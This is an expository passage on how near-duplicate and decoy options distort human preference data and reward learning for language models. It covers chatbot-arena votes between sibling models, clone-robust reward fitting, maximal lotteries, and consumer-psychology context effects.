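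If two models share most of their strengths and quirks, these cancel out in a direct comparison, and the vote depends on the few details that differ. A theory based on limited attention predicts instead that votes between near-copies will be close to random, because near-copies are hard to tell apart. If people's valuations follow a normal distribution and unrelated models are uncorrelated, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. Voters also called more ties between related models, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

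The estimates depend on how ties are treated. When a tie counted as half a win for each side, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A model with ties as a separate outcome gave 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13.

Timing does not appear to explain the effect. The site often shows new models just after launch, frequently against their predecessors, and both voters and models change over time. But giving each model a separate score every week hardly changed the multipliers, and unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a *k* of 0.99. The effect also persisted in English prompts, in coding and other prompts, and after the researchers matched the mix of prompts across related and unrelated pairs. They also compared each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by shared opponents, which didn't require fitting *k*. Direct log-odds rose 0.99 times as steeply as the implied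 ones for unrelated pairs, but 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 times as steeply for versions, sizes and same-lab pairs.

The newer data are 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The three multipliers together differ from 1 (*p* = 0.004), but each one's interval includes or nearly includes 1 with the same minimum of 50 votes per pair. The sample is too small to show whether the effect has weakened.

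In both periods, similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. In the 2025 votes, adding family labels to similarity of wording barely improved the prediction. In the earlier votes the labels still helped, so surface similarity may not explain the whole effect.

### Why the leaderboard hardly changes

About 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. A larger multiplier for related models widens the predicted gap between them without reversing it. When Bakshi and colleagues added the multipliers and terms for ties to the 2023–24 leaderboard, models moved by an average of 2.2 points on the Elo rating scale. No two related models swapped places, and no model moved more than 8 points. A lead of 8 points means a win rate of only about 51%.

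A lab deciding whether to replace an old version of a model with a new one needs the odds between related models, where the error is larger. On votes not used in the fit, the log-odds between related models from ordinary scores were about 9% too close to zero. The correction roughly halved this error, but it did not carry over well to newer models. Multipliers learned from the 2023–24 votes did not measurably improve predictions of the winners in 2025 votes between related models, and they tended to overcorrect.

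Comparing sibling models directly avoids this error. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 decisive votes between two siblings were enough to estimate one's win rate over the other to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against unrelated models remained biased by about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the lab collected.

### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena voters never see menus of three. If the nested logit with the Arena multiplier for versions held on such menus, adding another equally good version of a model would raise the log-odds of choosing an unrelated model over the original by 0.19.

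To look for such a shift, Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive models answer 200 Arena prompts. The models included two pairs that differed in version and two pairs that differed in size. Four other language models, each from a different lab, acted as judges. They made 138,400 judgments in total, each time picking the best answer from a menu of two or three.

Each test compared two menus. One held answers from two siblings and an outsider. In the other, a placebo, meaning an unrelated model matched in strength to the second sibling, replaced that sibling. The shift is the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the first sibling when the second sibling is present, minus the same log-odds when the placebo is present. Substitution between siblings would make this shift positive.

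The average shift over the four judges was +0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. Individual judges ranged from +0.07 to +0.14. A shift of 0.10 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, far less than the doubling in the bus example. A randomly chosen placebo gave the same average, so a difference in strength does not explain the result. In an exception among size pairs, the larger sibling tended to take choices from the outsider when Claude Haiku 5.5 was the judge.

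For three of the four judges, the nested logit with λ fitted to pairs of answers predicted choices among three answers worse than IIA did.

### How pooling can produce substitution

The shift of +0.10 comes from choices pooled over all 200 prompts. When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt and combined the results, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed clear shifts of +0.12 each. The shifts for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (−0.04) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (−0.10) were not distinguishable from zero.

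Pooling different kinds of prompts can create a shift even if every choice obeys IIA. Suppose two equally good siblings each beat an outsider by 9 to 1 on coding prompts and lose to it by 9 to 1 on requests for poems. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, each sibling wins 50% of its votes against the outsider. When both siblings are on the menu, under IIA the outsider gets 1/19 of the choices on coding prompts and 9/11 on poems. Averaged over all prompts, the outsider gets 44% and each sibling gets 28%. The pooled log-odds of the outsider over a sibling rise from 0 to +0.43, although the odds on each kind of prompt are unchanged. This happens because the second sibling wins mostly on coding prompts, where it takes most of its choices from the first sibling.

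Pooling can also make votes between siblings look unusually decisive. Suppose one sibling beats the other by 2 to 1 on every prompt, and the weaker sibling beats the outsider by 9 to 1 on code but loses by 9 to 1 on poems. The weaker sibling then wins 50% of its votes against the outsider, and the stronger one wins 56%. From these results, a single score per model predicts that the stronger sibling wins 56% of votes against the weaker, but it actually wins 67%.

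The judges' choices are consistent with this explanation. In two-answer menus, the correlation between two models' win shares across prompts was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, but 0.09 for unrelated models. The evidence from Arena votes is less clear. Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 topics raised the multipliers in the 2025 data to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Differences between those broad topics therefore don't explain the effect, though differences between prompts within a topic still might.

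Differences between people have the same effect as differences between prompts. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color and trim. A person's choice between the pony and a bicycle depends on whether they prefer animals or machines, while their choice between the bicycles depends on much smaller influences. The commuters may also differ in their tastes. If half of them almost always drive and the other half almost always take a bus of either color, each commuter's odds can stay constant when the second bus is added, while the totals come out close to 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

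### Substitution in human ratings

Bakshi and colleagues also looked for substitution in PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated answers from 21 chatbots. Each person saw up to four answers at once and rated them from 1 to 100. The researchers used 7,990 opening turns and treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice.

Ratings of related models tended to rise and fall together. After adjustment for each model's average, the correlation between two answers on the same menu was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for sizes, 0.33 for other models from one lab and 0.14 for unrelated models. There was much weaker evidence that related models took choices from each other. When a related model was also on the menu, the log-odds of choosing an unrelated model over the original changed by +0.17 for versions, −0.03 for sizes and +0.04 for other same-lab models,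 and all three intervals included zero. Only Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 showed a clear shift, of +0.40, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.69. The data contain just one other pair of versions, so they provide little evidence of how common such shifts are.

Whether the cause matters depends on what is being predicted. A company predicting how many users each of its chatbots will attract needs the pooled shares, which shift even if the only cause is that people bring different prompts. A reward model scores replies to a given prompt, so differences between prompts need not distort its scores in the same way. Differences between people can still distort them, because developers usually train one reward model on many people's choices.

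Two replies sampled from the same policy may be the closest near-duplicates in preference data, and if votes between them are too decisive, the fitted rewards will misstate the gaps. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on human comparisons of summaries collected for a 2020 study. Over the whole data set, comparisons between two samples from one policy had a *k* of 1.17. In the part used to train reward models, *k* was only 1.02, and among pairs of model-written summaries, votes were less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers consider the result inconclusive.

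## How near-duplicates in the data distort the learned reward

Developers fit reward models to people's choices on the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is offered. If people split their choices between near-duplicate replies, the fitted model can give its highest scores to other replies that most people like less.

### Two messages of one kind and one of the other

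Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with a population in which each person likes one of two kinds of message. People don't care which message of their preferred kind they get, so they pick among them at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer cats, 40% prefer dogs, and every menu consists of "cat", "feline" and "dog". The cat lovers split evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The softmax can match these shares exactly, but only if the score of "dog" exceeds that of "cat" by ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Training then pushes the chatbot towards "dog", although most people prefer cats.

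If the menu has only "cat" and "dog", the shares are 60% and 40%, and "cat" scores higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. The people and their tastes are the same in both cases, but the order of the scores is reversed.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust. Whether it is depends on how developers split the choice. Suppose they record that the chosen message beat each of the others. "Dog" then beats "cat" on 40% of menus, "cat" beats "dog" on 30%, and the people who pick "feline" add nothing to this comparison, so the odds still favor "dog" by 4 to 3. If people rank all three messages instead, 60% put "cat" above "dog", and pairs taken from the rankings give the right order.

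### The condition for failure

If all the scores were equal, the softmax would predict that cat messages' share of the choices equals their share of the places on the menus. In the example, cat messages fill two thirds of the places but get only 60% of the choices, so fitting gives them a lower score than the dog messages.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a theorem for menus that the starting policy fills at random. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer cats, ζ the probability that the policy writes a cat message, and *k* the number of messages on a menu. Menus with only one kind of message don't affect the order of the scores, because everyone has to choose that kind. On the other menus, cat messages fill an average share of the places equal to

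F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^*k*) / (1 − ζ^*k* − (1 − ζ)^*k*)

When *k* is at least 3 and *p* < F(ζ), the reward model scores dog messages higher, even if *p* is more than one half. For pairs, F is always one half, so the kind of message that most people prefer always gets the higher score. If the policy writes cat messages 80% of the time, F is 0.66 for menus of four and 0.78 for menus of ten, so in both cases dog messages score higher even when 60% of people prefer cat messages. A policy that already writes mostly what people want therefore makes this error more likely.

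In the theorem, the trained policy approaches writing only dog messages as the number of recorded choices grows, because the reward term grows with the data while the penalty for moving away from the starting policy stays fixed. If the penalty kept a weight of 1 relative to the reward, a reward gap of ln(4/3) would multiply the odds of writing "dog" rather than "cat" by only 4/3. Training would still move the policy in the wrong direction, but much less.

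The same condition applies to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to fit the recorded choices. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy is the same as the one found by fitting a reward model first. Most developers train on pairs, which avoids this failure. But larger sets of options are common when software suggests several messages to a customer-service worker and records which one the worker sends.

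### A reward model trained on menus of four

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a neural reward model. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected 200 answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 answers tended to be concise, and the GPT-4 answers tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, telling it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question the other 70%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers it had to choose from.

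One training set had 800 pairs of answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 menus of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, the same accuracy as always choosing GPT-4's answer. The model trained on menus of four was right less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

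The learned order was wrong because GPT-4's answers filled 75% of the places but got only 70% of the choices. Each got about 23%, while the one answer from GPT-3.5 got 30%. A softmax that matches these shares gives GPT-3.5 a higher reward, by ln(9/7) or about 0.25. If the simulated annotators had preferred GPT-4 80% of the time, the order would have been correct.

The experiment shows that a neural reward model trained on ordinary text can make the predicted error, but not how often human choices produce it, because the researchers used one prompt and wrote the two kinds of annotator into their instructions. Real people may care about the differences between three informative answers. Bakshi and colleagues found only weak substitution between answers from related models. Language models that stand in for people may also have their own menu effects. When Rajput and colleagues gave the Jev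 service longer lists of labels, the shift in its log-odds grew with the logarithm of the number of labels.

### Algorithms that fail even on pairs

Other training methods go wrong even when every menu has only two options. *Inclusive learning* trains a policy to reflect the variety of people's tastes, so if 60% of people prefer cats, 60% of the policy's messages should be about cats. It scores each message by the logarithm of the probability that the policy writes it, with no separate reward model.

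Because people choose any cat message over any dog message by 3 to 2, the algorithm makes each cat message 1.5 times as likely as each dog message. With 10 cat messages and *m* equivalent dog messages, the total probability of a cat message is 15 / (15 + *m*). This is 60% when *m* is 10, as intended, but 13% when *m* is 100 and 1.5% when *m* is 1,000. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to favor long messages. An idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so the policy would tend to express the long idea even if most people preferred the short one.

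They prove that a related method, *sequence likelihood calibration*, fails in the same way. It trains the policy to make the chosen message more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because it multiplies the starting policy's total odds of cat to dog messages by a factor that depends on the scores but not on the number of wordings.

### How copies change average win rates

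Training on pairwise comparisons protects a standard reward model from distortion by near-duplicates when there are only two kinds of reply, but not always when there are more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem that explains why. With unlimited data and a separate score for each reply, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their average win rate against the other replies in the data, which voting theorists call the *Borda rule*. The ranking therefore depends on which replies the data include and how often.

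Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 70% prefer Y to Z. X's average win rate is 60%, and Y's is 55%. If we add two copies of Z and compare every pair equally often, X still averages 60%, but Y rises to 62.5% because three of its four opponents are now Z or a copy of Z. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Halpern and colleagues point out that text generators produce many near-copies. A policy's replies to a prompt often cluster around a few answers, which it paraphrases, reorders or pads. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

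*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines how a learning algorithm should handle near-duplicate replies. An algorithm is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a reply sufficiently close to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and barely changes the scores of all the earlier replies. Closeness is measured by the distance between the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. The researchers prove that the standard method of fitting reward models lacks this property, even with enough data to know every pairwise win rate exactly.

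### Giving crowded replies less weight

Their remedy weights each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that is closer to it than to any other reply in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. In the example with X, Y and Z, Y's weighted average returns to 55% if the three copies of Z divide the weight that Z had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three replies at corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which get 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last reply at (0.9,1) changes the weights of the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The last reply and its near-copy together get 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the last reply had alone. The researchers prove that the weighted method is robust to near-copies if people's valuations change gradually between nearby replies.

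Procaccia and colleagues tested weighting on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average score at first, but art overtook it when they added near-copies. With weighting, the averages hardly changed. The differences were small with both methods, at most about 0.1, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%. The researchers say the study doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice, and that a plain request to describe Paris might not produce such distinct groups.

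The theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice a reply may appear in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar replies so that each group has more comparisons. Developers still have to decide what counts as similar, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding and distance measure. If an embedding places a correct answer close to one with a single wrong date, the method can treat them as near-duplicates even though readers care about the difference.

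*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes another method, by Hollender and Kraiczy, for reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. Their loss weights make the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences when each score is a weighted sum of features.

### Putting similarity into the choice model

Another approach is to change the formula that links scores to choices. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, did this for robots that learn from people's movements. A robot arm can take endless slightly different routes to the same place, so near-duplicates are unavoidable. Their model, LESS (for "limiting errors due to similar selections"), divides each option's usual weight by the amount of similar material around it:

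P(A from M) is proportional to exp(s(A)) / [sum of similarity(A, j) over every option j in M]

The sum includes A's similarity to itself. Similarity falls as the distance between two options' features grows, and a bandwidth parameter controls how quickly. The model builds on a rule from Gul and colleagues in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it.

LESS corrects the pet example. If "cat" and "feline" are fully similar to each other and unlike "dog", the formula halves the weights of "cat" and "feline". Shares of 30% for "cat", 30% for "feline" and 40% for "dog" then imply that "cat" scores higher than "dog" by ln(3/2), the same gap that pairwise comparisons give. But when there are two options, their similarity sums are equal and cancel, so LESS reduces to the ordinary softmax. It can therefore correct for copies in choices among three or more options, but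 not for their effect on average win rates in pairwise data.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model with 77 people who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the existing one and equally short. The softmax predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. The added routes therefore drew choices disproportionately from the similar route. But with only 37 people in this group, the true share going left could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 57%, so the study can't show whether the added routes drew choices only from the similar one.

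The formula also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. If the person's route has many similar alternatives, a robot using the softmax treats it as weak evidence because so many other routes would have been nearly as good. If the route has few similar alternatives, the robot draws too strong a conclusion. In simulations, robots using either model inferred preferences better when that same model had generated the demonstrations.

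The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. A robot can't consider every possible route, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample. When the robot learned from one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax from one sample to the next with samples of up to 100 routes, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations together, the softmax was more consistent. The researchers could not measure which method was more accurate because they didn't know people's true preferences.

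### Luce's condition and Arrow's condition

Xu and colleagues criticize reward learning for assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) criticize it in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* for violating IIA. Both criticisms are right because the two papers use "IIA" for different conditions.

So far, IIA has meant Luce's condition on choice probabilities. Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name applies to group decisions and requires that whether a group ranks A above B depend only on how its members rank those two options. Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy this condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid giving one person all the power.

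Maura-Rivero and colleagues show the violation of Arrow's condition with five people choosing a color. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. With only these colors in the data, blue wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Suppose green is added and all five rank it just below red. Red then wins every comparison with green and 40% of those with blue, so its average win rate is 70%. Blue's is still 60%, because three of the five prefer it to either color. If the data compare every pair equally often, red's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than blue's. This implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

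The fitted scores satisfy Luce's condition because they give the same odds of blue over red whether or not green is on the menu. They violate Arrow's condition because adding green to the data changed the scores. Conversely, when "feline" is added to a menu of "cat" and "dog", people's choice probabilities violate Luce's condition, but a majority vote between "cat" and "dog" satisfies Arrow's because its result stays the same.

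The researchers confirmed the reversal by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. RLHF without green produced a policy that almost never answered "red", but adding green to the comparisons made the policy answer "red" nearly every time. The switch was so complete partly because the researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero.

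### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing average win rates with a *maximal lottery*. A lottery here is a probability for each option. For any two options, let the margin m(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*,

sum of *p*(a) × *q*(b) × m(a, b) over all options a and b ≥ 0

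In other words, when we draw one option from *p* and another from *q*, people on average like the one from *p* at least as much. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras (1965) and notes that linear programming can compute these lotteries efficiently.

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other by majority. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it wins with or without green. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a policy with a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it answered "blue" nearly every time in both cases. They also tested a cycle, in which majorities prefer one color to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The policy trained with RLHF settled arbitrarily on one color, while theirs gave each color a probability of about one third.

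For text, *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates a maximal lottery by training a policy to write replies that people prefer to those of a competing policy. There are so many possible replies that one is unlikely to beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest it is enough for the policy to stay within the smallest set of replies in which every member beats every reply outside it.

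A maximal lottery never picks red, even though two in five people prefer it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether changing the payoffs in the contest between policies could produce a chosen mixture, such as one that matches people's choice shares. The paper proves that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences can guarantee this, even if those preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

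Under maximal lotteries, adding an option can also raise another option's probability, which never happens in a random utility model. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. If a third option beats A but loses to B, the three form a cycle, and B's probability rises from 0 to 1/3. Maximal lotteries are therefore a rule for deciding what a policy should write rather than a forecast of what people will choose.

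Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose every majority in that cycle is only 50.1%. The third option's win rate against B then differs from A's by 0.2 percentage points, but adding it raises B's probability from 0 to 1/3.

Established voting rules have a similar weakness. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, calls two candidates perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as all five people did with red and green. Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze are immune to perfect clones. He proves that with four or more candidates, none of these rules is immune to approximate clones in general, however few voters rank another candidate between the two. Approximate clones seem to be less of a problem in practice. In data from Scottish local elections, small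 deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the outcome.

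## Added options that change how the others are judged

When Maura-Rivero and colleagues added green to the colors, the fitted scores changed, but all five people still judged red and blue as before. In other cases, an added option changes how a person judges the existing options, which psychologists call a *context effect*. It can change the odds of choosing one existing option over another even if hardly anyone picks the new one.

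### The beer that almost nobody chose

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among products in six categories, including beers, cars and restaurants. Two numbers described each product. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
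| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target *dominates* the decoy, which costs the same and is worse, but the competitor doesn't dominate it because the competitor costs more. Students picked decoys only about 2% of the time, yet the target's share was 9.2 percentage points higher on average when a decoy was present, and it was higher in 18 of 24 comparisons. This increase is called the *attraction effect*. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Starting from an even split, a gain of 9.2 points is a log-odds shift of about 0.37.

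Adding a decoy can increase how often people choose its target. This is surprising because a decoy usually resembles its target more than it resembles the competitor, so under the similarity effect the target would lose more choices than the competitor.

The attraction effect also breaks a rule called *regularity*, which says that adding options never raises the share of an option already on the menu:

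P(A from M) ≥ P(A from N) whenever menu N contains every option in menu M

Regularity is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Substitution is consistent with it, since the red bus changed the odds between the car and the blue bus without raising either share. Every random utility model also satisfies it, because each person's ranking stays fixed when an option is added. For the target's share to rise, some people who would pick the competitor from two beers must pick the target from three. No fixed ranking of the three beers produces that switch, so no choice of nests or correlations can reproduce the effect.

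The effect was smaller when the same students chose with and without the decoys. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

### Options in the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would also gain from being in the middle, even if it did not dominate any other option. He called this the *compromise effect* and tested it with 372 students. In one test, some students saw two apartments, while others also saw a third that they could read about but not choose.

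| Apartment | Condition rating | Share with two shown | Share with three shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 miles away | 90 | 50% | 34% |
| 6 miles away | 75 | 50% | 66% |
| 1 mile away | 60 | – | Unavailable |

The students could choose from the same two apartments in both cases, so a record of the available options alone would not include the cause of the shift.

Over 11 comparisons, an option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the middle option, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. Most of these comparisons were between two menus of three options. For example, a $299 television offered alongside a $350 one got 48% of choices when the third television cost $146, which put the $299 one in the middle, and 23% when the third cost $503. The effect is large, but a comparison like this doesn't test regularity, because neither menu contains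 the other.

Simonson also found an attraction effect, and in one case it changed which option most people chose. When people chose between two cars, 39% picked the one with the smoother ride and worse mileage. That car's share was 62% when the options included a third car that it dominated.

### Why a useless option matters

One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality. When the two beers are rated 50 and 70, the competitor's 20-point lead looks large, and adding a beer rated 40 makes it look smaller. A wider range should then help the target more, but when Huber and colleagues tried decoys that extended the range twice as far, the target's share rose by the same 13 points. A decoy at $2.20 with a quality of 50, which adds a price between the other two, raised the target's share by only 4 points.

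Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for a reason they could give for their choice. "It beats that one on quality at the same price" is a reason nobody can dispute. To test this, he told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify their decisions. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger in this group. The compromise effect was 2.6 points larger, which was not significant, so the need for a defensible reason explains the attraction effect better than the compromise effect.

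Neither explanation requires the decision to be a purchase. Trueblood found the similarity, attraction and compromise effects in a single task that asked for perceptual judgments instead of preferences.

### Do the effects survive realistic options?

In 2014 two groups of researchers reported that the attraction effect mostly disappears when options aren't presented as stylized tables of numbers. They found it much less often when pictures or words described the products, and one group usually failed to find it when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews the dispute. Huber, Simonson and other defenders of the effect replied that it can occur only if people notice that one option dominates another, and if the decoy isn't repellent, as a rotten apple would be. Some of the failed tests did not meet these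 conditions.

The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. If the effect depends on people noticing dominance, it should be weaker where dominance is hard to see, as in most comparisons of long texts.

Later experiments fit this reading. Rath (2025), who used rectangles, argues that results with visual stimuli are mixed because only some arrangements make the dominance clear. Some earlier studies with triangular arrangements had found the reverse effect, in which people chose the target less often when the decoy was present. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, call the attraction effect robust for numeric options and distinguish visual attributes that vary in quantity from those that vary in kind.

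Realistic conditions don't always weaken context effects. Lang cites an experiment in which the attraction effect grew when people had to pay for what they chose. Real payment weakened the compromise effect in two other papers and made no clear difference in a third. Of the 460 tests of context effects that Lang found in leading marketing journals, only 30 made at least some participants pay for the product they picked, and only seven took place in a real shop, restaurant or similar setting.

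*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, gives the broadest recent estimate. It distinguishes an option's share relative to one rival from its share of all choices. All three effects reliably changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly changed shares of all choices.

Whether regularity fails, or only IIA, matters for choosing a model. Suppose A and B split choices evenly, and C then takes 10 percentage points, all from B. A still has 50%, but its log-odds over B rise by 0.22. IIA fails while regularity holds, and a random utility model can fit the result by assuming that the people who choose C would otherwise choose B. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that IIA failed throughout, but regularity failed only when the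 decoy favored the higher-quality brand.

The evidence against constant odds is strong, but the evidence that added options raise the shares of existing options is weaker and depends on the case. Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one way, and that leading theories make different predictions for other arrangements.

### Good reasons to let the menu matter

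The decoy results look like errors, and a developer might want to remove them from preference data. But some choices depend on the menu for good reasons. The economist Amartya Sen made this case in a 1993 paper on the internal consistency of choice. He examined two conditions that theorists often treat as requirements of rationality:

- *Contraction consistency:* someone who picks *x* from a menu also picks *x* from any smaller menu that still includes it.
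- *Expansion consistency:* someone who picks *x* from each of several menus also picks *x* from the menu that combines them.

Regularity is contraction consistency's counterpart for choice frequencies. If someone always picks *x* from the larger menu, regularity requires them to always pick it from the smaller one.

Sen's best-known example is a polite guest who is offered a fruit basket. If it holds one apple, the guest takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If it holds two, *y* and *z*, the guest takes one, say *y*. The guest therefore picks *y* from {nothing, *y*, *z*} but not from {nothing, *y*}, which violates contraction consistency. The guest also picks nothing from {nothing, *y*} and from {nothing, *z*}, but not from {nothing, *y*, *z*}, which violates expansion consistency. Yet the guest likes apples equally in every case and follows the same sensible rule of never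 taking the last one.

That example depends on a social norm about the menu, but in another of Sen's examples the menu carries information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine reveals something about the host, even though the tea is the same.

Huber and colleagues cite two similar cases from earlier work. A woman in a small town may avoid a hat if the shop has a second one like it, because she doesn't want to see a neighbor wearing the same hat. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes willing to order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. In both cases adding an option raises another's share, so regularity fails. Huber and colleagues point out that their own results don't rely on rules of this kind, but they mention that students may have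 assumed the decoy was a popular beer and moved towards the target because they wanted to choose what others would. If so, some of the attraction effect comes from what people inferred from the set of options.

One reply to Sen is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, so the guest is consistent. But if every option's description includes its menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and choices from one menu give no evidence about preferences on another. To carry a preference over, an analyst has to know which features of the menu the person cares about, and can't learn that from the choices alone.

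The same difficulty arises with chatbot replies. Suppose an annotator prefers a confident answer about a medicine to a cautious one. The annotator then sees a third answer, which mentions a dangerous interaction that the confident answer leaves out, and switches to the cautious one. The third answer has changed the preference between the first two, as a decoy would, but here the later choice better reflects what the annotator wants because the annotator now knows about the interaction.

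### Judging behavior against the best available

Options can also affect a judgment by serving as the standard for it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied how people compare short clips of behavior, such as a few moves by a delivery van. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best the van could have done. If every move has a predictable result,

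regret(clip) = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a position. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(clip 1) − regret(clip 2))]

Because V depends on everything the van could do, a new route can change a preference between two old clips. Suppose each move costs 1 and a delivery earns 50. Two clips start at the same place and last two moves. The first ends 10 moves from the destination and the second ends 6 moves away. Each clip's rewards sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 4 and 0, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the second clip. Now suppose a bridge opens that leaves the end of the first clip only 2 moves from the destination. The clips and people's goals are unchanged, but the regrets become 0 and 4,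 so the regret model predicts that 98% prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. In predicting these preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. People therefore paid attention to where a clip led as well as to the rewards within it. The experiment used a single map, so a reversal like the one at the bridge remains an untested prediction of the model.

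If the regret model is right, the rewards carry over to the larger set of routes even though the recorded preferences between clips do not. A system that has learned the rewards can recalculate V when the bridge opens. A system that assumes people compare reward sums may not learn the right rewards. For clips of equal length, it predicts the same preferences whether each move has a reward of −1 or +1. With a reward of +1, the best plan is to drive around forever without delivering. Comparisons of short clips wouldn't reveal this mistake, but it would ruin the policy once the van could choose how long to drive.

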